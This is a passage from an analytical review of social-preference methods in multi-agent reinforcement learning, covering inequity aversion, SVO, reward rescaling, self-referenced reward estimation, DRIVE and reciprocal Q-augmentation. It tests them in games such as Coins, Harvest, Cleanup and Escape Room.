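Each prisoner saves a year by defecting, whatever the other does, so both face the same dilemma. But when the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects, the cooperator's reward is −3 and the defector's is −5. Anyone who took a higher reward as a sign of selfishness would wrongly blame the cooperator.

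With the original rewards, inequity aversion gives the two prisoners opposite incentives. The first is always ahead, so only the guilt penalty applies to it. Cooperating adds a year to its sentence but narrows the reward gap by three, so with a guilt weight above one third it cooperates even with a defector. The second is always behind, so only the envy penalty applies. Defecting shortens its sentence by a year and also narrows the gap by three, so envy strengthens its reason to defect. The second prisoner therefore exploits the first, and their rewards are −5 and −3 respectively.

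Normalisation sets each prisoner's worst reward to 0 and best to 1. Two cooperators then have equal rewards, and an exploited cooperator has a lower reward than the defector. If the penalties use these normalised rewards, a prisoner who defects against a cooperator serves one year less but incurs a guilt penalty for being 1 ahead. A guilt weight above 1 therefore makes mutual cooperation stable for both prisoners, although mutual defection is also stable.

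Negative rewards cause another problem for SVO. When both prisoners cooperate, the first prisoner's reward angle is $\arctan(-6/-1)$, or about 81°. That angle normally describes an agent that gives nearly everything away, but this prisoner serves one year while the other serves six. Mixed signs also make the angle ambiguous, as Demir and colleagues point out. An agent with a reward of 2 whose co-players average −2 has an angle of −45°, and so does an agent with a reward of −2 whose co-players average 2, although the first looks selfish and the second highly altruistic. The two-argument arctangent found in most programming languages would distinguish these two cases, but it would not correct for unequal scales.

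Normalisation works perfectly here because the second prisoner's rewards are the first's shifted by five. In an asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma from a laboratory study by Charness and colleagues, the two players get 10 and 13 if both cooperate, and 7 and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 13 if it is the first player or 15 if it is the second, and the cooperator gets 2. After normalisation, the rewards for mutual cooperation are 0.73 and 0.85, so an inequity-averse pair would still incur a small penalty for cooperating.

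### Running ranges and agent-specific weights

Demir and colleagues' *Fair&Local* versions of inequity aversion and SVO rescale each agent's reward trace, give different types of agent different weights, and use reports from nearby agents instead of access to everyone's traces.

In a game played over many steps, nobody knows an agent's best and worst possible traces in advance. The method therefore uses the highest trace so far, $H_i$, and the lowest so far, $L_i$:

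$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - L_i}{H_i - L_i}$$

Only the social term uses $\hat e$, and the agent's own reward enters its objective unchanged. If an engineer tripled all of one agent's rewards, its trace and range would both triple, so $\hat e$ would stay the same.

The social term is then multiplied by a weight $\phi_i$ for each type of agent. The idea is that an agent whose actions affect others more should meet a higher standard, much as a progressive tax asks more of people with higher incomes. The extended version of *Fairness over Equality* lists the weights:

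| Method and game | Low-reward | High-reward | Standard | Special ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion, Coins | 4 | 12 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Inequity aversion, Harvest | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SVO, Coins | 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| SVO, Harvest | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Besides holding powerful agents to a higher standard, these weights can compensate for differences in scale. Gaps between rescaled traces never exceed 1, so a designer may need larger weights to keep the penalties noticeable. High-reward agents also need a larger penalty than low-reward agents to be equally affected, because the method subtracts it from larger rewards. In Coins, their weights are three times as large, which matches the ratio of their rewards. The agent with a special ability in Coins has a lower weight than a standard agent, although its thefts have an extra effect on the game. This is hard to reconcile with the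 stated principle of holding powerful agents to a higher standard. Designers have to choose all these values by hand, and Demir and colleagues suggest that agents could learn them in future.

### When rewards are comparable

Economists and philosophers have long argued over whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) counts a comparison as meaningful only if it stays true under every rescaling that leaves the available information unchanged. If each person's utility can be rescaled separately, neither "Ann is better off than Bob" nor "Ann gained twice as much as Bob" is meaningful.

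Artificial agents have the same problem. Tripling a selfish agent's rewards doesn't change which policies are best for it, so we can't tell from its behaviour which scale is right. An engineer can read the scale in the code, but it may only reflect a programmer's choice of units.

List argues that comparisons are still possible if people adopt a suitable convention, such as treating certain states as equally significant for everyone. One such convention, the *zero-one rule*, sets everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argued that this rule is the only correct way to compare how far people's preferences are satisfied. Under the rule, however, someone who is good at imagining bliss counts as worse off, because their best outcome is further from their actual situation. Hausman found such results so implausible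 that he took them as a reason not to equate well-being with satisfied preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments fail to show that the rule is the only option.

A running range has a similar flaw, except that the distortion comes from an agent's past luck or greed instead of its imagination. Suppose two Harvest agents each eat an apple every five steps. With the decay of 0.891 per step used in these experiments, both traces average about 1.8. But one agent earlier ate ten apples in ten steps, which raised its trace to 6.3, while the other's trace has never been above 2.3. After rescaling, the first agent's trace averages about 0.29 and the second's about 0.80. The greedier agent now looks poorer, and its more restrained neighbour receives a guilt penalty for seeming to be ahead.

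Whether to rescale at all depends on what the rewards mean. If two companies happened to choose different units, rescaling removes a meaningless difference. But if an apple really does three times as much good to one agent as to another, rescaling discards a reason to let that agent have more. Splitting 300 apples equally between agents that value them at 0.5 and 1.5 produces a total reward of 300, and giving them all to the second kind produces 450. (In the unequal Cleanup test by Mohamed and colleagues, no learner divided apples by value, even with access to true rewards.)

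The proportional objective of Xu and colleagues adds up the logarithms of the agents' expected returns, so tripling one agent's rewards only adds a constant and leaves the best policies unchanged. It therefore doesn't require reward ranges, but it works only if the expected returns are positive, which Coins doesn't guarantee.

### How a report travels

In the original methods, every agent has everyone's current trace. In the Fair&Local versions, each agent keeps its own list of estimates, with a time stamp for each, and updates it at every step:

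1. For each agent out of view, it finds the visible neighbour with the most recent estimate of that agent. It copies this neighbour's estimate from the previous step, along with the time stamp.
2. It adds its latest reward to its own trace, updates its highest and lowest values, and rescales the trace.
3. It copies the current rescaled trace of every agent it can see and stamps it with the current step.

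It then computes its inequity or SVO penalty from the list.

For example, suppose agent B sees agent C at step 200, when C's rescaled trace is 0.8. B then meets nobody until agent A sees it at step 210. A can't see C, so it copies 0.8 from B, with the time stamp 200. If C has eaten nothing in those ten steps and its lowest trace is 0, its true value is now only 0.25. Second-hand estimates can go out of date quickly because traces fade quickly. Demir and colleagues report that the average age of the estimates in Harvest soon became low during training.

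As written, the rule also has a small defect, because in step 1 the agent considers only its neighbours' estimates. If A last saw C at step 209 and B last saw C at step 200, A would replace its newer value with B's older one as soon as C left A's view. Including the agent's own estimate in the comparison would fix this.

### Coins and Harvest with unequal agents

The experiments use deep Q-learning, in which each agent trains a network to estimate the value of every action. Demir and colleagues ran each method ten times. Each network's only input is an image of the 11-by-11 area around the agent, so the agents need reports to compute their rewards during training but not to act after it.

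In the two-player Coins game with unequal rewards, a coin of either colour is worth 0.5 to one agent and 1.5 to the other. The low-reward agent loses 1 for each coin of its own colour that the other agent takes, and the high-reward agent loses 3. Agents without a social term took every coin they could, and their average return fell to zero. Standard inequity aversion led to some cooperation but worked poorly for the high-reward agent, and standard SVO helped only a little. With Fair&Local inequity aversion, both agents learned to take only their own coins. Fair&Local SVO also did better than standard SVO.

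In Harvest, apples were worth 0.5 to five agents and 1.5 to the other five. Agents could zap each other with a beam that removed the target from the game for 25 steps. Under standard inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

The size of the envy penalty helps explain this. If all ten agents eat an apple every five steps, a high-reward agent's trace is about 1.8 above a low-reward agent's. At the envy weight of 3 used here, each low-reward agent loses about 3 per step to the penalty and earns only 0.1 per step from apples. Eating still increases its total reward, because each apple narrows the gap. The low-reward agents probably stopped eating because they received a large penalty whatever they did, which made the benefit of any one apple hard to learn.

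Under standard SVO, the low-reward agents kept playing but seem to have targeted the high-reward ones. When all agents eat equally often, a low-reward agent's angle is about 65° and a high-reward agent's is about 32°, so neither meets the target of 45°. A low-reward agent can reduce its angle by zapping a high-reward agent. If the victim's trace keeps fading while the victim is out of the game, the trace loses 94% of its value in 25 steps.

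Both types zapped others about equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, so Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were targeting them. This evidence is indirect, since their measures don't record who zapped whom and high-reward agents may have been hitting one another. The difference in time out of the game disappeared with Fair&Local SVO, and the agents also spread their harvest more evenly over the episode. With Fair&Local inequity aversion, both types harvested actively and zapped less.

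Two more tests gave the agents equal rewards but unequal abilities. In Coins, when one agent took the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. This backfired among selfish agents, because the other agent then took most of those coins. In Harvest, five agents had a wider beam. Standard inequity aversion improved on selfish learning in both games, but in Harvest it widened the gap between agents with wide and normal beams. The Fair&Local version closed that gap and reached cooperation faster in Coins. SVO gave similar results.

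### Did local reports help?

Demir and colleagues conclude that local feedback matches the performance of global access. Their experiments can't establish this, because the Fair&Local versions differ from the originals in access, rescaling, and weights all at once. In Coins, each agent sees the whole map, so every report is current and local access is the same as global access. Any improvement there must come from rescaling, the weights, or both.

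Only Harvest tests the local reports, and the better results there could have several causes. In the version with unequal beams, the two types' traces had similar ranges, so the method had no difference in reward scale to correct. The improvement may have come from the weights, which were 50% higher for agents with wide beams. The original methods had no agent-specific weights, and the researchers had checked their settings on games with identical agents.

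A fairer test would train two groups with the same rescaling and weights, giving one everyone's current traces and the other only local reports. Adding each change separately to the original methods would show how much each one contributes. So far, the Harvest results show that agents can learn to cooperate using delayed, second-hand reports, but not how much the delays hurt performance.

### What neighbours still disclose

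Local feedback depends on other agents' private rewards, although Demir and colleagues describe it as "eliminating the need for direct access to other agents' internal information." An agent can't observe a neighbour's trace, so the neighbour has to calculate it from its own rewards and send it. The method limits which agents receive the trace directly, but relaying passes it on to agents out of sight.

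Even after rescaling, a receiver can work out when each of a neighbour's rewards arrived and how large it was relative to the others, provided the neighbour's lowest trace is 0 and its highest isn't changing. As with ordinary traces, the receiver subtracts the decayed old value from the new one. The result is the neighbour's latest reward as a share of its range. The receiver doesn't learn the scale, but it doesn't need the scale to predict what a selfish agent will do.

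The method also doesn't check whether reports are true. Suppose a greedy Harvest agent has a rescaled trace of 0.9 and a standard neighbour has 0.5. The gap adds about 0.53 per step to the neighbour's envy penalty, which gives the neighbour a reason to fire. If the greedy agent reports 0, that penalty disappears and the neighbour incurs a small guilt penalty instead. An agent could also invent a report about another agent. Because receivers prefer the most recent time stamp, a false report marked as new would replace a true one that is slightly older.

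*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) discusses this weakness in its own method, DRIVE. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its own reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own reward. If a defector gets 0 and an exploited cooperator averages −3, the reply is −3. The defector then learns from −3 and the cooperator from 0, so defecting no longer gives an advantage.

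DRIVE can maintain cooperation when all agents' rewards grow or shrink together. In tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Coins and Harvest, it did so under four such patterns, apart from brief dips when rewards came close to zero. But the proof assumes that every agent's rewards change in the same way. In the prison example, if both prisoners cooperate and the first reports −1, the second, whose average reward is −6, replies with −5, and the first is penalised for cooperating.

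Multiplying everyone's rewards by the same factor doesn't change the incentives under inequity aversion, because the penalties grow in proportion, although Altmann and colleagues also present the method as sensitive to changing rewards. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, inequity aversion failed at both the original and the larger scale. With those payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile only if the weight on guilt is above one third, and the weight listed for their experiments is 0.05.

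The DRIVE paper acknowledges that the method relies on truthful reports. Because the sender uses only the lowest reply, a single neighbour can penalise a defector by reporting honestly or a cooperator by lying. The paper suggests random audits as a possible remedy. An auditor would need either access to the private rewards or its own estimate of the reward an agent got from its observed actions.

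## Judging others by a model of one's own reward

An agent, like an auditor, could estimate a co-player's reward from observed actions, using its own rewards as a guide. If it got a reward of 1 for eating an apple, it can assume that a co-player gets 1 for eating one. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, tried an early version of this idea with a simulated robot and a cat that could harm each other. The robot's algorithm swapped the two on the map, used the robot's own value estimates to judge the cat's position, and gave the result some weight in the robot's objective. The greater this weight, the less often the robot harmed the cat, although the robot also took longer to learn to survive.

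Mohamed and colleagues had each agent use a model of its own reward to estimate its co-players' rewards, which ordinary social preferences need as input. They also trained agents on the same games with the co-players' true rewards, so the estimated and true rewards can be compared directly as inputs.

### Fitting the model and applying it to a co-player

During training, agent $i$ receives every co-player's observations and actions, but only its own reward. It fits a network $f_i$ to its own experience by minimising the squared error

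$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(f_i(o_i, a_i, o_i') - r_i\right)^2$$

where $o_i$ is its observation, $a_i$ its action and $o_i'$ its next observation. It then applies the same network to co-player $j$:

$$\hat r_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j')$$

The estimate $\hat r_{ij}$ is the reward that agent $i$ would expect in $j$'s place. The network can transfer from one agent to another because each observation is centred on its own agent. An apple one step from $j$ appears in the same position in $j$'s observation as an apple one step away in the same direction from $i$ would in $i$'s.

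The model can estimate only the kinds of reward that agent $i$ has received. In five-player Escape Room, if two co-players are at the lever and two are at the door, a third pull raises the co-players' average reward from −0.5 to 4.5. Agent $i$ can recognise this benefit only if it has itself left through the door. Otherwise its model may assign 0 to leaving, so the estimated average would stay at −0.5 whether or not it pulls.

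An agent that settles into cleaning the river can also forget that apples give reward, because it stops eating them and its recent experience then contains no apple rewards. Each agent therefore stores up to 2,048 of its own steps with nonzero rewards and keeps training its reward model on them. The social preference stays off for the first 20,000 steps while the model learns.

Agent $i$ sums the estimates into a reward trace $e_{ij}$ for each co-player and uses the traces in one of three social preferences. A benevolent preference adds $\alpha$ times the co-players' average trace to the agent's objective. An SVO preference adds a weighted sum of that average and the agent's own trace. The third preference is the inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues.

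### Changing the reward or the policy update

The estimates can enter learning in two places. In *self-referenced reward* (SRR), the agent learns from

$$u_i = r_i + F_i(x_{i1}, \dots, x_{iN})$$

where $F_i$ is the social preference and $x_{ij}$ is the trace $e_{ij}$, with or without an adjustment for the future. Both the policy and the critic learn from $u_i$.

*Self-referenced advantage* (SRA) leaves the reward and the critic alone and changes only the weight of each action in the policy update. Agent $i$ runs its own critic $V_i$ on $j$'s observations to judge whether $j$'s step went better than expected:

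$$\hat\delta_{ij} = \hat r_{ij} + \gamma V_i(o_j') - V_i(o_j)$$

It combines these errors over later steps, as PPO does for an agent's own advantage, and rescales the result into a score $q_{ij}$ with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its own advantage, rescaled in the same way, is $q_{ii}$. Under the benevolent preference, the policy update uses

$$\Psi_i = q_{ii} + \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij}$$

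Suppose that pulling the lever gives an agent a score of −0.5 and its co-players an average score of 0.4. At $\alpha = 3$, the value Mohamed and colleagues chose for five-player Escape Room, the total is $-0.5 + 3 \times 0.4 = 0.7$, so the agent becomes more likely to pull, although its own score alone would make it less likely to.

Inequity aversion works poorly in SRA. An agent that is ahead shifts weight from its own score to the scores of those behind. But being ahead doesn't reduce its reward, so it has no incentive to stop being ahead. Inequity-averse agents trained this way never opened the door in Escape Room.

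The adjustment for the future, or *look-ahead*, adds agent $i$'s own estimate of what it would go on to earn from $j$'s position:

$$x_{ij} = e_{ij} + w\gamma V_i(o_j'), \qquad w = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}$$

The factor $w$ puts the critic's estimate on the same scale as the trace. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a trace decay $\gamma\lambda$ of 0.975, $w$ is 0.4. An agent that earns 0.1 per step indefinitely then has a trace of 4 and a discounted return of 10, which $w$ scales to 4.

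### Tuning seeds and Nash welfare

Mohamed and colleagues used five agents in Escape Room and Cleanup and seven in Harvest. In the main tests, every agent saw the whole map. For each combination of method and preference, they tried a range of settings on three random seeds and picked the setting with the highest mean score minus one standard deviation. They then trained new agents with that setting on eight new seeds.

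They made this choice once by collective return and once by *Nash welfare*, which rewards both a large total and an even division:

$$\text{NW} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log(1 + R_i)\right) - 1$$

Here $R_i$ is agent $i$'s average return, with negative returns counted as zero. In Escape Room, 5 is added to every return before this step. Five agents with 300 apples each have a Nash welfare of 300. If one has none and the other four have 375 each, the total is still 1,500 but the Nash welfare falls to 114. Except where noted, the results here are for settings chosen by collective return.

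### Escape Room and the standing ledger

The best possible total in five-player Escape Room is 17. Agents trained on their own rewards ended near 0. Given their co-players' true rewards, both benevolent and inequity-averse agents reached 17. Inequity-averse agents also reached 17 using SRR with the look-ahead, and benevolent agents using SRA averaged 15.7.

Of 16 self-referenced variants, only three reached 90% of the best total with five agents, and only two did with twelve. Benevolent agents using SRR without the look-ahead never opened the door. Mohamed and colleagues explain that agents that never reach an open door have no reward to recognise in others, whereas a critic can already assign higher values to better positions.

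In the successful groups, the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode and lost 1 each time, while the other two earned 10. To spread this cost, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a *standing ledger*, a running average of every agent's return over past episodes, with co-players' returns estimated by the agent's own reward model. An agent that has been ahead has its positive rewards reduced:

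$$r_i - \kappa\,\frac{a_i}{a_i + c_i}\max(r_i, 0)$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent's average lead over its co-players, with the lead counted as zero for any co-player it trails. The scale $c_i$ is the size of the agent's own average return plus the mean size of its co-players' returns. The parameter $\kappa$ sets the strength of the reduction.

An agent that always exits leads three co-players by 11 and is level with the fourth, so $a_i = 8.25$ and $c_i = 10 + 3.25 = 13.25$. The fraction is 0.38. At $\kappa = 1$, its next exit counts as 6.2 instead of 10, and at $\kappa = 4$ it counts as −5.3. If everyone has earned the same on average, the reward is not reduced.

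With the ledger at $\kappa = 1$, inequity-averse agents using SRR shared the lever on all eight seeds. The worst-off agent gained 1.3 per episode on average instead of losing 1, but the total fell from 17 to 13.1. The agents had learned to share the job but not to coordinate whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever at the first step with probability 0.35. If they chose independently, exactly three of the five would pull 18% of the time, which matches the observed frequency.

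Access to true rewards did not solve this problem. When Mohamed and colleagues replaced the private ledgers of benevolent SRA agents with a single shared ledger of true returns, the total stayed at 13.5. Giving each policy its standing as an input also made no difference, and would require a deployed agent to keep watching what happened to its co-players. In Cleanup, none of 24 settings with the ledger clearly improved on SRA without it.

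### Who goes without in Cleanup

In Cleanup, the most productive group trained on true rewards left its poorest agent with nothing.

| Training in Cleanup, five agents | Collective return | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 | 37 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 70 |
| Benevolent, SRR | 1,512 | 0 | 85 |
| Benevolent, SRA | 1,286 | 83 | 214 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | 178 |
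| Inequity-averse, SRR with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 270 |

With true rewards, the benevolent groups split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing.

Mohamed and colleagues found that, for each social preference, their best self-referenced learner divided the return more evenly than the learner with true rewards. The difference seems to come from where the estimates enter learning rather than from access to true rewards. In the table, benevolent agents using SRR, which puts the estimates where the true rewards would otherwise go, produced nearly the same total as benevolent agents using true rewards and also left one agent with nothing. The division became more equal only when the estimates were moved to the policy update.

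The experiments did not include an SRA learner with true rewards, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from that move. Even with SRA, the two poorest agents did 89% of the cleaning, where an equal split would be 40%. Only the inequity-averse SRR groups came close to sharing the work equally. Their two poorest agents did 51% of the cleaning, and every agent ate about a fifth of the apples.

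### Did true rewards hurt inequity aversion?

The inequity-averse groups using estimates produced 40% more than those using true rewards. This would be strange if the estimates were only a substitute for true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the result to the trace, which measures only past earnings. An agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. With true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, agents stopped eating on every tuning seed, so tuning selected a weak penalty. They argue that the look-ahead corrects the comparison between agents by crediting the cleaner with the apples it can expect.

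If so, the problem comes from judging by past outcomes rather than from knowing the true rewards. Wei and colleagues had made a similar criticism of inequity aversion, arguing that judging this way causes trouble in games with a lot of chance. Their own method, which did better, compares future returns and still uses true rewards.

The full-view results do not include a true-reward learner with the look-ahead, so the comparison changes both the source of the rewards and the look-ahead. Adding the look-ahead doubled the collective return of inequity-averse SRR agents. Without it, they would have earned roughly 680, less than the 964 that agents earned with true rewards.

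It is also unclear how the look-ahead closes the gap. Suppose an eater has a trace of 4 and a cleaner has a trace of 0. If the critic assigns both positions a value of 10, the look-ahead adds 3.96 to each, and the eater is still 4 ahead. The gap shrinks only if the critic assigns the cleaner's position a higher value. With values of 18 for the cleaner and 10 for the eater, the gap would be 0.8. But both agents can eat new apples, and the eater is closer to them. The critic may still assign the eater's position a lower value, because it is trained on the whole objective, which includes penalties for being ahead. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their explanation directly.

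Results for other group sizes complicate the picture further. Each cell gives the collective return, then the lowest.

| Agents | Inequity-averse, true rewards | Inequity-averse, SRR with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 820 / 216 | 664 / 160 |
| 5 | 964 / 96 | 1,353 / 252 |
| 7 | 345 / 11 | 1,006 / 100 |

True rewards did better with three agents. In groups of seven, SRR reached 1,069 even without the look-ahead, so the look-ahead can't explain its advantage there. The seven-agent groups also had different penalty weights, because Mohamed and colleagues tuned each learner separately. Training both kinds of agent with the same weights, warm-up period and look-ahead would be a better test of whether true rewards do any harm.

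### Harvest, where true rewards produce more

In Harvest, agents with true rewards had the highest totals. The table includes a control whose agents only rescale their own rewards and ignore everyone else's.

| Training in Harvest, seven agents | Collective return | Lowest return | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 211 | 28 | 30 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 1 | 6 |
| SVO, true rewards | 744 | 3 | 27 |
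| Benevolent, SRA | 416 | 9 | 36 |
| Inequity-averse, SRR with look-ahead | 271 | 0 | 15 |
| Rescaled own reward (control) | 302 | 31 | 42 |

Benevolent SRA agents learned some restraint, eating their apples at step 195 on average, compared with step 46 for agents trained on their own rewards. When an agent strips a patch, its critic assigns lower values to the co-players' positions, and this drop counts against the action.

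Estimating rewards was hardest in this game. The reward model used image features that the network had learned for choosing actions, not for recognising rewards. The fining beam made estimation harder still, because a hit subtracts 50 from its target's reward. A model that predicts −45 for a hit has a squared error of 25, while one that predicts 0 for an apple has a squared error of only 1. Training therefore mainly reduces errors on the beam and can leave the apples poorly predicted.

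Most of the group gained little from the extra apples collected with true rewards. In the benevolent groups, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. The control had a higher Nash welfare than any agents with a social preference, so the SRA agents' score of 36 is weak evidence that they acted to benefit one another. Part of their gain over own-reward agents may also come from rescaling.

Inequity aversion with true rewards failed badly here. Its agents averaged a total of −1,935, and results varied enormously between seeds, because agents in some groups fined one another heavily. With access to true rewards, envious agents could see who was ahead at every step.

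### Smaller views and larger groups

Mohamed and colleagues also restricted each agent to a 15-by-15 window in Cleanup and Harvest, retuned every method and trained for longer. Benevolent SRA agents still cooperated, collecting about 1,280 apples in Cleanup, or 1,725 when their networks had memory. Benevolent agents with true rewards collected more (about 1,900, or 2,196 with memory), but again left their poorest agent with nothing.

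In Cleanup, inequity-averse SRR agents with the look-ahead earned a return of 0 without memory and only about 400 with it. Their reward estimates still had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards, so poor estimates did not cause the low returns. Removing the look-ahead raised the return from 0 to 111. Adding it to agents with true rewards lowered their return from 573 to 0.

The error probably comes from the critic, which learned to value windows that its own agent had seen. A co-player's window shows another part of the map, so an agent that has always stayed in the orchard has little basis for valuing a view of the river. If it values that view too low, it appears to be better off than the cleaner and receives a penalty for an advantage that may not exist.

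SRA performed worse in larger groups. In Escape Room with ten agents, benevolent SRA groups averaged 31 out of a possible 45, and with twelve agents they earned nothing. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the policy update averages the co-players' scores, so each co-player counts for less as the group grows. At $\alpha = 3$, a single co-player's score has a weight of 0.75 in a group of five and 0.27 in a group of twelve.

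But averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because the benevolent preference in SRR takes the same kind of average. SRA also rescales every score to the same spread, which makes an agent's loss of 1 at the lever look as large as a co-player's gain of 10 at the door. Inequity-averse SRR agents stayed at the optimum in groups of three to twelve. In nine-agent Harvest, nearly every method with a social preference collapsed into heavy fining, whether its agents had true rewards or estimates.

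### When an apple is worth 2 to some agents

In Mohamed and colleagues' Cleanup test, two of the five agents value apples at 2. The other three underestimate these two agents' rewards, and the two overestimate the rewards of the other three.

Self-referenced agents still divided the return more evenly than agents with true rewards. Under the benevolent preference, the lowest return was 101 for self-referenced agents and 1 for agents with true rewards. The corresponding figures were 121 and 16 under SVO, and 224 and 117 under inequity aversion. Under all three preferences, the two high-value agents in the self-referenced groups ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice as much.

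An example suggests why inequity-averse agents accepted this. Suppose everyone eats an apple every ten steps. With a decay of 0.975, the true traces are 4 for an ordinary agent and 8 for a high-value one. But an ordinary agent estimates everyone's trace at 4, and a high-value agent estimates everyone's at 8, so neither detects any inequality. Judging others by one's own reward therefore tends to equalise apples rather than rewards. When reward scales are not comparable, a designer may or may not want this.

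The test cannot show whether wrong estimates cause agents to make worse choices, because agents given the true values did not act on them either. Mohamed and colleagues suggest trying inequity aversion with true rewards and a strong penalty for being ahead, since those agents would respond to the difference. The test also changed only the size of one reward. If some agents got no reward from apples and were instead rewarded for waste in the river, the others' models would assign rewards to the wrong events.

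### What the agents still need to see

The trained policies act only on their own observations, so they need no information about rewards after training. Mohamed and colleagues write that during training their agents need "nothing that an agent could not have obtained by watching." This is true when every agent sees the whole map, because an agent can redraw the map around a co-player to get that co-player's view. It is not true when agents see only small windows, because each agent receives its co-players' windows, which include squares it cannot see and therefore have to be transmitted to it.

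For cars on a road, this would mean a continuous feed of other cars' camera images and control inputs, which a rival manufacturer might consider more sensitive than a list of rewards. The experiment by Bussmann and colleagues has the same problem. Its algorithm constructs the cat's view even when the robot can't see the cat, which they acknowledge "requires omniscience".

An even larger concession is that agents in the main tests share a reward function, so an agent that isn't given a co-player's reward still has nearly everything it needs to calculate it. The tests are good evidence that agents don't need direct access to co-players' rewards, but only for environments where those rewards are not very private to begin with.

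A common reward function may not be enough if agents have different roles. Yang and colleagues also built an asymmetric version of Escape Room, in which one player pulls the lever and only the other earns 10 at the door. The first player would never receive that reward, so a model learned from its own rewards would probably fail to predict how pulling the lever benefits the other player. The ordinary version avoids the problem because any agent may end up at the door.

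The designers also used true rewards to choose each method's settings. They compared settings by collective return or Nash welfare, both of which require every agent's returns, and in five-agent Cleanup they compared 108 candidates. A manufacturer that could not read rival cars' rewards would have to tune its social preference in a simulator or by some other measure. Tuning matters because a badly chosen penalty can stop the agents from eating altogether.

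### Co-players with other goals

Agents can also use their own experience to model co-players with different goals. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent feeds possible goals into its own policy and looks for the goal that best predicts what its co-player does.

Senadeera, George and colleagues (2023), in *EMOTE*, instead translate the co-player's observations. Suppose one agent collects green pellets and another collects red ones. A network learns the smallest change to the second agent's observation that would lead the first agent to choose the action the second one chose. In this case, the change is to swap the two colours. The first agent can then apply its own value estimates to the altered observation and infer that red pellets are to its co-player what green ones are to itself.

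The method would help with agents that want different objects, but less with apples worth 1 or 2, because it deliberately keeps the inferred values on the learner's own scale. It also needs the co-player to follow a fixed policy, and it needs access to the co-player's observations and actions. Senadeera and colleagues compare this access to robots sharing their sensor data.

Selfish partners are another gap, since Mohamed and colleagues report no tests that mix their agents with selfish ones. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, did test a related method this way. In their two-player games, an agent learns $Q_i(s, a_i, a_j)$, the value to itself of taking action $a_i$ while its co-player takes $a_j$. It predicts the co-player's response $\tilde a_j$ to each of its own actions, then adds its own value with the places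 swapped:

$$Q_i^C = Q_i(s, a_i, a_j) + \alpha\,Q_i(s, \tilde a_j, a_i)$$

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, if the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth $3 + 3\alpha$ and defecting 4. If it expects defection, cooperating is worth $4\alpha$ and defecting $1 + \alpha$. The agent therefore cooperates when $\alpha$ is above one third, even with a partner that always defects. Against a selfish PPO learner, agents of this kind averaged 0.7 per round and their partners 3.7.

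Morri and colleagues therefore trained a second policy with a minus sign in front of $\alpha$, which lowers the partner's estimated value. The agent switches to this policy temporarily when the partner's actions have been worth much less to the agent than cooperative ones would have been. Under this threat, selfish PPO learners learned to cooperate, and the pair earned 5.99 out of a possible 6 per round, compared with 2 when two PPO learners played each other.

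The cooperative version, playing against a copy of itself, also reached the best total when the two players' payoffs differed. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, one player received 7 for mutual cooperation and 9 for exploiting its partner, while the other kept the original payoffs. Swapping places gave the wrong values for the partner's rewards, but both players still ranked the four outcomes in the same order.

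In a small two-player version of Cleanup, switching helped less. Pairs of PPO learners earned 14, a PPO learner with the switching agent earned 16, and one with the always-cooperative agent earned 18, but results varied too much over five runs to separate these scores reliably. It is hard to punish a player that never cleans without also losing apples.

Morri and colleagues say their method requires no access to the co-player's rewards or policy. But the formula for their policy update averages over the co-player's actual action probabilities, so an agent facing a stranger would have to use its own predictions there as well.
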